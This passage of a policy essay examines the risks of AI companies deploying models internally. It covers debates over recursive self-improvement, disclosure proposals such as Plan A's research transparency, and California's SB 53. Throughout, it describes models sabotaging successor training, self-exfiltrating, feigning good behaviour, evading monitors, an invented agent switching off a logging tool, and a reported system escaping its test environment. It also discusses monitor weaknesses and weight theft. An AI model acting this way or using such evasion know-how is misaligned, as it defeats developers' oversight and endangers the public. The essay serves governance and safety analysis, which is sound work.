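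Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research necessarily means faster progress. AI researchers have tended to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an analysis of more than a billion citations across 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Automated research could make this worse. Narayanan wrote in a 2026 Substack note that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models.

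The AI Futures Project agrees that AI research might get stuck in established ideas but sees no fixed limit on the speed of progress. Its best example is driving. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of real-world testing. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. The delay therefore seems to come from how much data today's AI needs to learn something, and future AI may need far less, perhaps less than people do. The group also accepts that progress will be gradual, without a sudden jump, but argues that it could still be dangerously fast, just as Everest's slopes are gradual in this sense but too steep to ski down safely.

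The driving example is less decisive than it looks, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Faster learning also wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for years to see whether their tumours grow back. The reply suggests that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, which might remove some legal delays but not the wait for those results.

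The larger problem with the bottleneck argument is that its examples are mostly about benefits. Curing a disease requires trials, factories and the cooperation of doctors. A model that sabotaged its successor's training, or copied itself onto outside servers, would need none of these. The external limits that make sudden abundance unlikely therefore do less to rule out sudden harm.

### Who gives a model power

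Narayanan and Kapoor think that the word "intelligence" confuses the debate and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think AI acting alone should be compared with people working with AI. They predict that AI alone won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

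Narayanan and Kapoor divide a loss of control into two steps. First an AI system's growing capability brings it more power, and then people lose control of the powerful system. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering and computer security. Operators can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs for when something goes wrong.

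The AI Futures Project finds the attack on "intelligence" unhelpful. It cites a tongue-in-cheek paper that uses similar arguments to prove that, because size has no single measure, no machine could ever be larger than a human, even though a jumbo jet clearly is. It also sees no reason why today's human level should be the limit of forecasting skill, when methods have improved several times since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that these improvements came from training and tools, which was their point. They don't deny that forecasting will improve, only that an AI working alone would become far better at it than people who also have AI.

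The two sides agree about control more than they might seem to. The AI Futures Project considers control invaluable while AI is close to human level, and in one ending of *AI 2027* a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But the project expects control to fail against AI much more capable than the people controlling it. Similarly, good passwords protect a company from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence service. Intelligence services themselves supplement computer security by trying to make sure that their staff aren't working for the enemy.

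The distinction between capability and power is useful for thinking about internal deployment, because how much harm a model could do depends heavily on its permissions. But the people who set those permissions at an AI company also want research to go faster. They may let a model edit training code or launch experiments because it is useful, and they don't need approval from anyone outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor partly intend their view as advice. They write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI. A company that ignored this advice would make their forecast less reliable.

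Both camps later agreed on one such limit. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, they wrote that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres and technology companies.

### Small tasks before large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system has to behave well in minor jobs before people trust it with consequential ones. In their view, the thought experiment in which a powerful AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and takes over the world's resources to do so, rests on a misunderstanding of how organisations adopt technology. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

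A deceptive model might behave well in minor jobs in order to get important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside a model in ways it can't easily prevent, and that better AI also helps people detect deception. They don't rely on any one test, and also want defences in the systems the model might attack.

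As a counterexample, the AI Futures Project points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 its developer released an untested update, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". It continued for hours before the company briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. The developer did shut Grok down and change it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but only after a huge audience had seen it misbehave. Still, much less is at stake when a chatbot posts abuse than when an AI runs a power grid.

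AI companies' own research is a harder case because most of the brakes on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weak there. The AI Futures Project notes that AI companies face little regulation and are extremely good at using AI, so nothing in particular stops them from adopting their latest models immediately. They don't have to send private data to an outside supplier, and the people who know how the research is done work near the people training the model. A company does pay for a failed training run, but it might not pay for all the harm if a flawed agent weakened the safety training of a model that millions of people later used.

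Adoption inside these companies has been quick. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote less than 5% of Anthropic's code before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the company put Claude's share of merged code at 80%. In August, OpenAI's research agents passed the mark of three workdays of work for every human workday. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) had forecast in February that, within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. But three quarters of American businesses don't use AI.

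Narayanan's own research makes this contrast harder to explain. His team tested the accuracy and reliability of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Reliability included whether an agent gave the same result each time, handled small changes, detected its own failures, and failed in ways that people could repair. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan uses this to explain why businesses have been slow to hand work to agents. But AI companies handed over most of their coding during roughly the same period, so they can't have been waiting for reliability to improve greatly.

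On the diffusion view, AI companies have delegated many tasks to agents while keeping control of the process. Even an unreliable agent can be very useful for coding, because engineers can test, review and undo code. In his keynote, Narayanan divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and taking responsibility for the result. He thinks agents have sped up only the second part, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with.

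This probably describes most of the code that agents write, but it is less reassuring about code that trains or monitors the next model. A subtle flaw there might pass every test, and people can't read all the code as its volume grows. The order of events also differs from the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A new model may start on AI research, among the most consequential work it will ever do, before any customer has tried it on something minor. AI companies do filter their models, but part of the filtering happens after staff have put them to real work, as with OpenAI's long-horizon model and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

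### Risks that might turn out to be zero

In early 2025, astronomers estimated that an asteroid called YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements. Further observations settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an analyst's estimate of a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade, which mostly reflects how unpredictable human affairs are and which more observation is unlikely to settle.

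In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when nobody yet knows whether it is zero and further research could find out. The possible impact of asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk, whereas nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative too, because the argument for it relies on testable assumptions about how AI systems behave. They also object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been so many, but forecasters have no comparable record for AI, and their guesses vary wildly.

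The AI Futures Project doesn't think the distinction works. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the lower-quartile estimate for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper-quartile was 40%, while two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the whole future would give nuclear war and an AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0% or 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either.

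According to the reply, setting speculative risks aside would be dangerous even if the distinction did work, because people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two attitudes to the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated from how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic, while others pointed out that most of the world, most of the time, changes slowly. The second group's rule of thumb was respectable, but the group was badly wrong about the virus.

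The AI Futures Project is probably right that the two kinds of risk differ only by degree. But it admits to inferring the advice it attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor never quite tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks, and they call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal. They also don't use "speculative" to mean small, and a 2% chance was enough to keep astronomers watching the asteroid. For misaligned research agents, much of the evidence that might settle the question is in AI companies' internal records, so the asteroid example, taken alone, supports looking inside the lab. It supports making that a low priority only if the other claims are also right, so that little harm could come from the lab in the meantime.

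### Their later writing on self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more guarded about recursive self-improvement. In a 2025 interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said they did not think its arrival would be an exception to the usual patterns of adoption. The AI as Normal Technology guide concedes in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

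Narayanan and Kapoor repeated this in their joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, published in Asterisk, and were more specific about what would count against their view. The statement defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can. If anyone developed and deployed it within the next decade, the diffusion view would have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to hold back self-improvement, but they agreed that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

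In July 2026, Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He said that he took this possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everybody out of work.

Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its work AI had automated, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan argued in a Substack note that handing over a task is different from automating a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an explosion. The chart's highest level of automation still stood at 0%. Many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code but were releasing software only moderately faster. He predicted that even if AI could do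 every task people knew how to specify, people would still have to do the ill-defined work between those tasks.

He welcomed this human bottleneck because it gives people opportunities to notice problems and intervene. "Full" recursive self-improvement could remove that bottleneck. He therefore said that a closed research loop, where AI improves AI without people, is arguably a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds.

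This considerably qualifies the original view. A closed loop would run inside an AI company, possibly long before any customer used the result, so a regulator who wanted to limit it would have to look inside the company. Narayanan seems to consider internal research a low priority only as long as people remain essential to it.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up AI development, but that this is far from an intelligence explosion. Anthropic wrote that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, though it might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in one year as they would once have gained in two, mostly because of AI assistance. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses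 to AI* that will gather evidence on both the prospects of self-improvement and the pace of adoption. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI changes society.

A rule aimed at closed loops would have to define when a loop has closed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI research would be automated gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrived. If they are right, people may keep approving experiments and reading summaries for some time after their approval has stopped making a difference, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether it still mattered.

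## What companies would disclose about internal models

An AI company can see how much of its research still depends on people, but outsiders mostly learn this only when the company chooses to tell them. Several proposals would have companies disclose more. Under the least demanding, a company would be asked to announce, perhaps anonymously, that one of its models has gained an important new ability. The most demanding would make it publish nearly everything about its research except the finished models. Fuller disclosure makes a company's claims easier to check but also gives away more to competitors and thieves.

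### Four measures from 2024

The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that companies disclose major new capabilities, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, publish safety cases, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could require these measures or companies could adopt them voluntarily, and each would be useful without the others. Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball made the proposal in October 2024. They still disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that had divided people who work on AI policy and that California's governor had vetoed the month before. But both were deeply uncertain about where AI was heading, and they thought the public couldn't sensibly decide whether to regulate it without knowing what companies were building.

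Capability disclosure addresses secret progress most directly. AI companies' safety plans list abilities that would call for stronger precautions, such as being able to automate much of AI research. Under the proposal, a company would tell the public when it first saw one of these abilities in a model, even if it had no plans to release the model. It would disclose only that the model had the ability, not how the company had achieved it. It could also report through the federal AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which would then announce that a developer had reached the capability without saying which one.

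An anonymous announcement would mainly hide the company's identity from customers, investors and the press. Competitors could quickly narrow down the list, because only a few companies train frontier models and each would know whether the announcement was about its own work. The news could still prompt them to work faster. Anonymity does have the clear advantage of giving companies less reason to exaggerate, since they can't advertise themselves with an announcement that doesn't name them.

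A bigger weakness is that each company decides what counts as a major capability, because it writes its own safety plan. Anthropic, for example, judged that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for automated research, which is making two years' progress in one. That threshold would therefore not have required disclosure, although staff had the model for six weeks before the company announced it. If companies set their thresholds that high, people may learn of an intelligence explosion only once it is well under way.

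Publishing a model's intended goals would let users tell a fault from a design choice. Anthropic has published the constitution it uses to train Claude, and OpenAI has published a model spec that describes how ChatGPT should behave. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted this to become standard practice, partly because outsiders can spot mistakes in a public document and partly because they think people have a democratic right to know what principles powerful AI is trained to follow. But such a document shows only what a company intends. It also may not describe the models used inside the company, where researchers often work with helpful-only versions that don't refuse requests.

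A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies would publish safety cases for their internal models, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. No regulator would have to approve them. Outside scientists would read them and point out errors. This would cost a government little, but companies could ignore the scientists. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested using the whistleblower protections in the final version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

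### A public leaderboard and outside testers

Kokotajlo asked for much more in his April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project against training AGI in secret. He wanted commitments that a company could not keep while hiding an intelligence explosion. For example, once its models reached a certain score on agreed benchmarks, the company would post a public leaderboard with its best internal results on every important measure of capability. Unlike a single announcement that a model has crossed a threshold, an up-to-date leaderboard would show how fast the company's models were improving, which is what people would most need to know during an intelligence explosion.

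However, a benchmark can't separate a good model from a much better one once both score near the maximum. Charnock and colleagues warn that the best models may be close to this point, called saturation, on two of the usual tests of progress towards automated research: RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which sets long software tasks. Scores could therefore level off just as research sped up, unless somebody kept adding harder tests. If the company picked the new tests itself, it could pick ones that made its progress look slow.

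Kokotajlo also wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to have access to every model that a company was still using internally. They would query the models through an API, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. The company would monitor them closely as they looked for faults and did alignment research. Without such a rule, Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether the newest models are aligned. He estimates that his measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into safety.

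The benefit is probably smaller than the numbers suggest. Most testers would have other jobs and no records of how the company had trained the model. They would also use the model through an interface, whereas the company's own agents can edit training code and launch experiments. A model that behaves well when a professor tests it might still behave badly when it has those permissions. Ten thousand people would be good at finding faults that show up in conversation or small coding tasks, but much less likely to find sabotage inside the company's research.

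Under Kokotajlo's proposal, a company would also keep a public safety case up to date, invite comments on it and encourage employees to post their own unvetted opinions of it, including criticism. These opinions might be more useful than another thousand testers, because employees know which steps of the safety case rest on weak evidence. Kokotajlo accepts that his measures would let some dangerous people find things out sooner, but thinks the benefits outweigh this.

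### A regular report

A leaderboard measures only what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how the company uses it. A model that writes training code under close review poses a different risk from the same model working alone for days. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies report regularly on their internally deployed models by answering questions in four categories.

| Category | Sample questions | What the answers could give away |
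|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the internal model relate to models on sale? How does it score on tests of AI research? What share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to it? | Research strategy, such as a new training run; a shift of computing power that makes rivals speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks does the model do? Does it work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Private working methods; light supervision that attracts regulators or bad press |
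| Safety mitigations | What monitors and limits the model? Has the company tried to make it fool its monitors? How does it score on tests for misalignment? | Weak points that an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? Which behaviours does it watch for, and how will it respond to them? | Poor internal processes; an excuse for other companies to do no better |

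Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks by giving the public a summary and sharing the sensitive details in confidence with regulators or independent evaluators such as METR. A company might tell auditors immediately that an internal model came from a new training run, and tell the public after a short delay. It could openly describe how it trains models to behave well, because that rarely reveals a specific weakness. But it would keep the design of its monitors confidential, since an attacker could use the design to evade them.

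Confidential access has already revealed weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found flaws in unreleased safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies then strengthened those safeguards. Confidentiality helps less when a company fears the regulator's own reaction, and a company that has to report its faults may not look as hard for them.

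It is also difficult to keep disclosure from affecting the race between AI companies. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to internal research, competitors might do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential where they could intensify competition. But this shift is one of the clearest signs that a company is automating its research, so confidentiality could deprive the public of the warning it most needs.

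The figure is also missing from the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would ask for first, which they chose because they offer large benefits and place little burden on companies. A company would explain which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards the internal models have, and what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. None of these disclosures requires a benchmark score, so benchmark saturation matters less here than it does for Kokotajlo's leaderboard.

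Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. A fixed schedule alone would be too slow. If Anthropic had filed a routine report the day before it gave its staff Mythos Preview, it would not have owed another until nearly seven weeks after it announced the model. Charnock and colleagues admit that "significant" still needs a definition. They discuss defining it as any change that invalidates the company's latest safety case. They would also want companies to report new kinds of privileged work, even if the companies thought their existing safety cases covered it.

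### An invented example

Suppose that an invented company, Larkfield, has an unreleased research agent called Tern. Its report for one quarter might look like this:

| Question | Public summary | Confidential detail |
|---|---|---|
| How does Tern relate to models on sale? | Tern is a further-trained version of Larkfield's best public model. | Larkfield is already training a successor, partly on data that Tern generated. |
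| How good is it at AI research? | It scores 96% on a public coding test, up from 95%. | It completes 60% of the week-long research tasks in Larkfield's private test, up from 35%. |
| How much computing power does it use? | About half of what Larkfield spends on running models internally. | 52%, up from 30%, with a breakdown by team. |
| What does it do? | It writes training code, runs experiments and generates training data. | It also recommends which experiments to scale up. Staff accept nine recommendations in ten. |
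| How long does it work unsteered? | Usually for hours. | A typical run lasts five hours. The longest lasted 41. |
| Who checks changes to the training pipeline? | Human experts review most of them. | Experts read 70% of 4,000 changes. Another model checks the rest, and staff reread one in twenty of those. |
| What safeguards does it have? | A separate model watches Tern and can pause it. Larkfield tests this monitor regularly. | Testers found six ways past the monitor. Larkfield has closed four. |
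| What may it not do? | Change its own weights or permissions, or release code to customers unsupervised. | Twelve employees can grant exceptions. They granted two. |
| What happens if it misbehaves? | Larkfield pauses it and investigates. | Larkfield paused it once, for eight hours, after it switched off a logging tool. |

The public summary is accurate but omits most of what would worry a careful reader. Tern gained one point on the public test and 25 on the private one. Human experts reviewed "most" changes to the training pipeline, but another model checked the remaining 1,200, and staff reread only 60 of those. No human looked at the other 1,140, which altered the code that trains Larkfield's next model. "Most" would still be accurate if the reviewed share fell from 70% to 51% the next quarter.

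Charnock and colleagues think a company could describe the scale of its human review with minimal downside, but for now they let companies decide what to put in the public version and what to keep confidential. Requiring a few numbers in the public version would be better. Competitors would learn very little from the percentage of changes that people review, and readers could follow it from quarter to quarter. The ways to get past the monitor should stay confidential, at least until Larkfield has closed the last two.

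A regulator who read the confidential version would still be relying on Larkfield's own figures. Charnock and colleagues recognise this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record. That seems optimistic, since a record deters lying only if somebody might discover the truth, and hardly any outsider could discover that Tern's longest run had really lasted 80 hours.

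For METR's May 2026 report on the risk of losing control of AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. A METR researcher who helped run the project described its limits in Planned Obsolescence. Every question to the companies needed an obvious connection with misalignment, so METR couldn't just ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the material. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

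### Publishing almost everything

If companies published the research itself, nobody would have to guess in advance which questions to ask. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended this in July 2026. It is another year-by-year scenario, but this time Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe what they think governments should do rather than what they expect to happen. In their "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The agreement depends heavily on "total research transparency", which Kokotajlo summed up in Axios' *First look* as openness about "everything but the model weights".

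The two governments would track down nearly all the world's AI chips and put them in data centres that both could inspect. Some of these data centres would only run finished models to answer requests (inference). Customers could send any request, but only answers from approved models could come out. Ordinary conversations would stay as private as they are today. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that limiting the connections between the chips would make such a data centre extremely inefficient for training.

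Companies would do all their training and experiments in separate research data centres. The AI agents that do AI research would run there too, since they need direct access to the machines. Each centre would keep model weights, models' internal signals, and some of the training data and settings in an opaque database that nobody could look inside, including the company's own researchers. A second, transparent database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI agents write down as they work.

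A public database would record whatever went into or out of the centre. Anyone could request material from it, or have an AI search it and write a summary. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the centre and experiment on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers. This goes well beyond Kokotajlo's proposal for ten thousand testers, who could only have questioned a model after the company had begun using it.

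To protect the weights, each centre would send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and people would bid for shares of that capacity. A new algorithm may need only a few thousand lines of code, which someone could send out almost instantly, but a model's weights are far larger. If they took up one terabyte (a million megabytes), a thief using the whole connection would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to copy them out.

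Although twelve days is short, the public would receive a copy of all outgoing data, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary data. Hiding them in 1% of the traffic would take about three years, and hiding them in 0.1% would take about 32. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that stealing weights over the network would take decades. For a one-terabyte model, that is true only if inspectors can keep the hidden share very small. Larger models would take proportionally longer.

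### How many algorithms would leak

Under total research transparency, companies would deliberately disclose their algorithms. Larsen, Kokotajlo and their co-authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. They expect the rest to stay in the data centre because it consists of enormous training datasets and similar material.

They compare this with two more secretive regimes. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors, who would publish redacted reports. The researchers could go home with what they had learned, and the group guesses that about 47% would leak. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not communicate with anyone outside. The guess there is that about 14% would leak. All three figures are very rough, and the group says that it has no expertise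 in security and would welcome better forecasts.

The leaks matter because they could help covert projects. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but better algorithms would shorten that time. The plan's main defence is for regulators to limit algorithmic progress, so that there are fewer new algorithms to leak, and let AI improve mostly through more computing power.

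The plan still favors the most open regime because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than covert projects. Governments would have to decide which training methods to ban and how capable AI should become each year. If the research were secret, the only experts with current information would work for the companies the rules were meant to restrain. Under filtered transparency, a small group of auditors would also have to catch every mistake in every safety case. With open research, academics and rival companies could check both the safety cases and the regulators.

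Openness would also change what companies want to discover. At present a company might develop models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read, because a competitor might otherwise do it first. Many researchers would regret this, since reading a model's reasoning is a useful way to catch misbehaviour. If every company had to share its methods immediately, a company that switched to neuralese would make its models harder to monitor and gain no lasting advantage.

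The group's preference for total transparency depends a good deal on its 47% security estimate, in which it admits having little confidence. If researchers would carry nearly half of all progress out of a guarded site anyway, full publication adds only about 20 percentage points to the share that gets out. But if better security could cut that share to 20%, full publication would more than triple it.

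### Trade secrets and the danger of a broken deal

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that forcing companies to publish their algorithms would weaken property rights and discourage them from inventing new ones. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that discouraging new algorithms was deliberate. The group would rather have companies find fewer algorithms because nobody can make the world forget one. It agreed that its policies would sharply reduce AI companies' profits in the short run. This reply answers Krier's objection only for readers who already think algorithmic progress is too fast. Readers who expect that progress mainly to bring cheaper and better products will see discouraging it as a major drawback.

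Krier also feared that the plan would give governments dangerous power over research. The reply was that the American government can already restrict or take over an AI company, and that openness would let citizens see whether it was treating companies fairly. The group also hopes that open training records would expose "secret loyalties", in which a company or government trains a model to serve it covertly. But one of the plan's authors acknowledged in a comment on the reply that most training data would sit in the opaque database, where only AI systems could audit it fully. Human readers might therefore miss a loyalty planted through the data.

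Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, was more sympathetic but worried about what would happen if the agreement collapsed. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he pointed out that companies would have to publish even the algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all of them almost at once, with far more computing power than exists today. Davidson expects computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under the plan. He uses an estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it 25 times as fast. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of three times as fast for each tenfold increase, or about nine times as fast overall.

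Publication would also help China catch up with American companies. Plan A is meant to give several countries frontier AI so that no single government controls it, but Davidson fears that if the deal failed, China might win the race that followed, leading to a global dictatorship. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

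The plan's main safeguard is that each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement broke down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling smaller disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that can learn on the job from little data. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly and start arguing about whether to allow it. Openness probably makes the argument better informed, but the governments still need a way to settle it.

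The group also acknowledges that a company required to publish every experiment may avoid those that could embarrass it, such as tests for misbehaviour in its own models. Auditors bound to secrecy might see more of that work than the public would.

### How reviewers received Plan A

Reactions to Plan A depended largely on whether the reviewer expected superintelligence soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who doubts that superintelligence would be anything like all-powerful, found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the critics' complaints about freedom made complete sense if AI was a normal technology but no sense if superintelligence was possible by 2030, and he didn't know which was true.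 Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon but did not endorse the plan, saying it needed more work and serious consideration.

The transparency proposals were better received than Plan A as a whole. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, disagreed with parts of the plan but loved its push for openness, even though OpenAI would lose many of its secrets. The writer Ramez Naam called the plan a recipe for authoritarianism, but he favours more transparency and third-party audits. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the plan would work, but thought it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to shut down AI development.

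The METR researcher thinks total research transparency would make AI far easier to govern, because outsiders could see for themselves whether a company was following the rules. But the researcher calls it "a very tall order", because the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. The researcher expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, preferably ones who work inside the companies for a time.

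Plan A doesn't require the most open regime. One of its authors wrote, in the discussion of the reply to Krier, that less demanding versions such as filtered transparency would also fit the plan. Kokotajlo never thought the plan was likely to be adopted. According to Lawfare, he had raised his estimate of its chances from 15% to 18% by August, after an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He complained that OpenAI was releasing details of the incident only a few at a time. He also told Lawfare that the scenario should perhaps have put serious American regulation before any deal with China, since domestic rules might be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

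## How current laws treat internal deployment

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, though these laws demand far less than Plan A would. Two senators have proposed a federal law. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The strictest duties in these laws usually begin when a company gives outsiders access to a model. A company that keeps a model to itself has lighter duties, and in the European Union it is an open question whether it has any.

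### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company comes under the act as soon as it starts training such a model, even if it never sells the model.

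However, the act requires a company to publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a new frontier model, which the act defines as making the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. This rule therefore didn't oblige Anthropic to publish anything about Claude Mythos Preview while only staff and testers had access to it.

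Each large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also cover how the company secures the weights of unreleased models, and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

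The act gives companies a lot of freedom. It sets no limit on risk and no method for measuring it, so what a company has to assess depends largely on the framework it wrote. Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, but a company can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

A company must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Reports must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so an unreleased model can clearly cause one. But only four kinds of event qualify:

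1. Someone gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
3. A company loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

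The act counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

Only a model's deception of its developer can therefore trigger a report before anybody is hurt or the damage passes a billion dollars. If China stole an American company's best internal model, as it does in *AI 2027*, the company wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt.

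The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the act counts as large. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. But Kwon and Casper point out that the office receives summaries rather than the underlying test results, and that the act gives it no independent way to check them.

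### New York, Illinois and the White House

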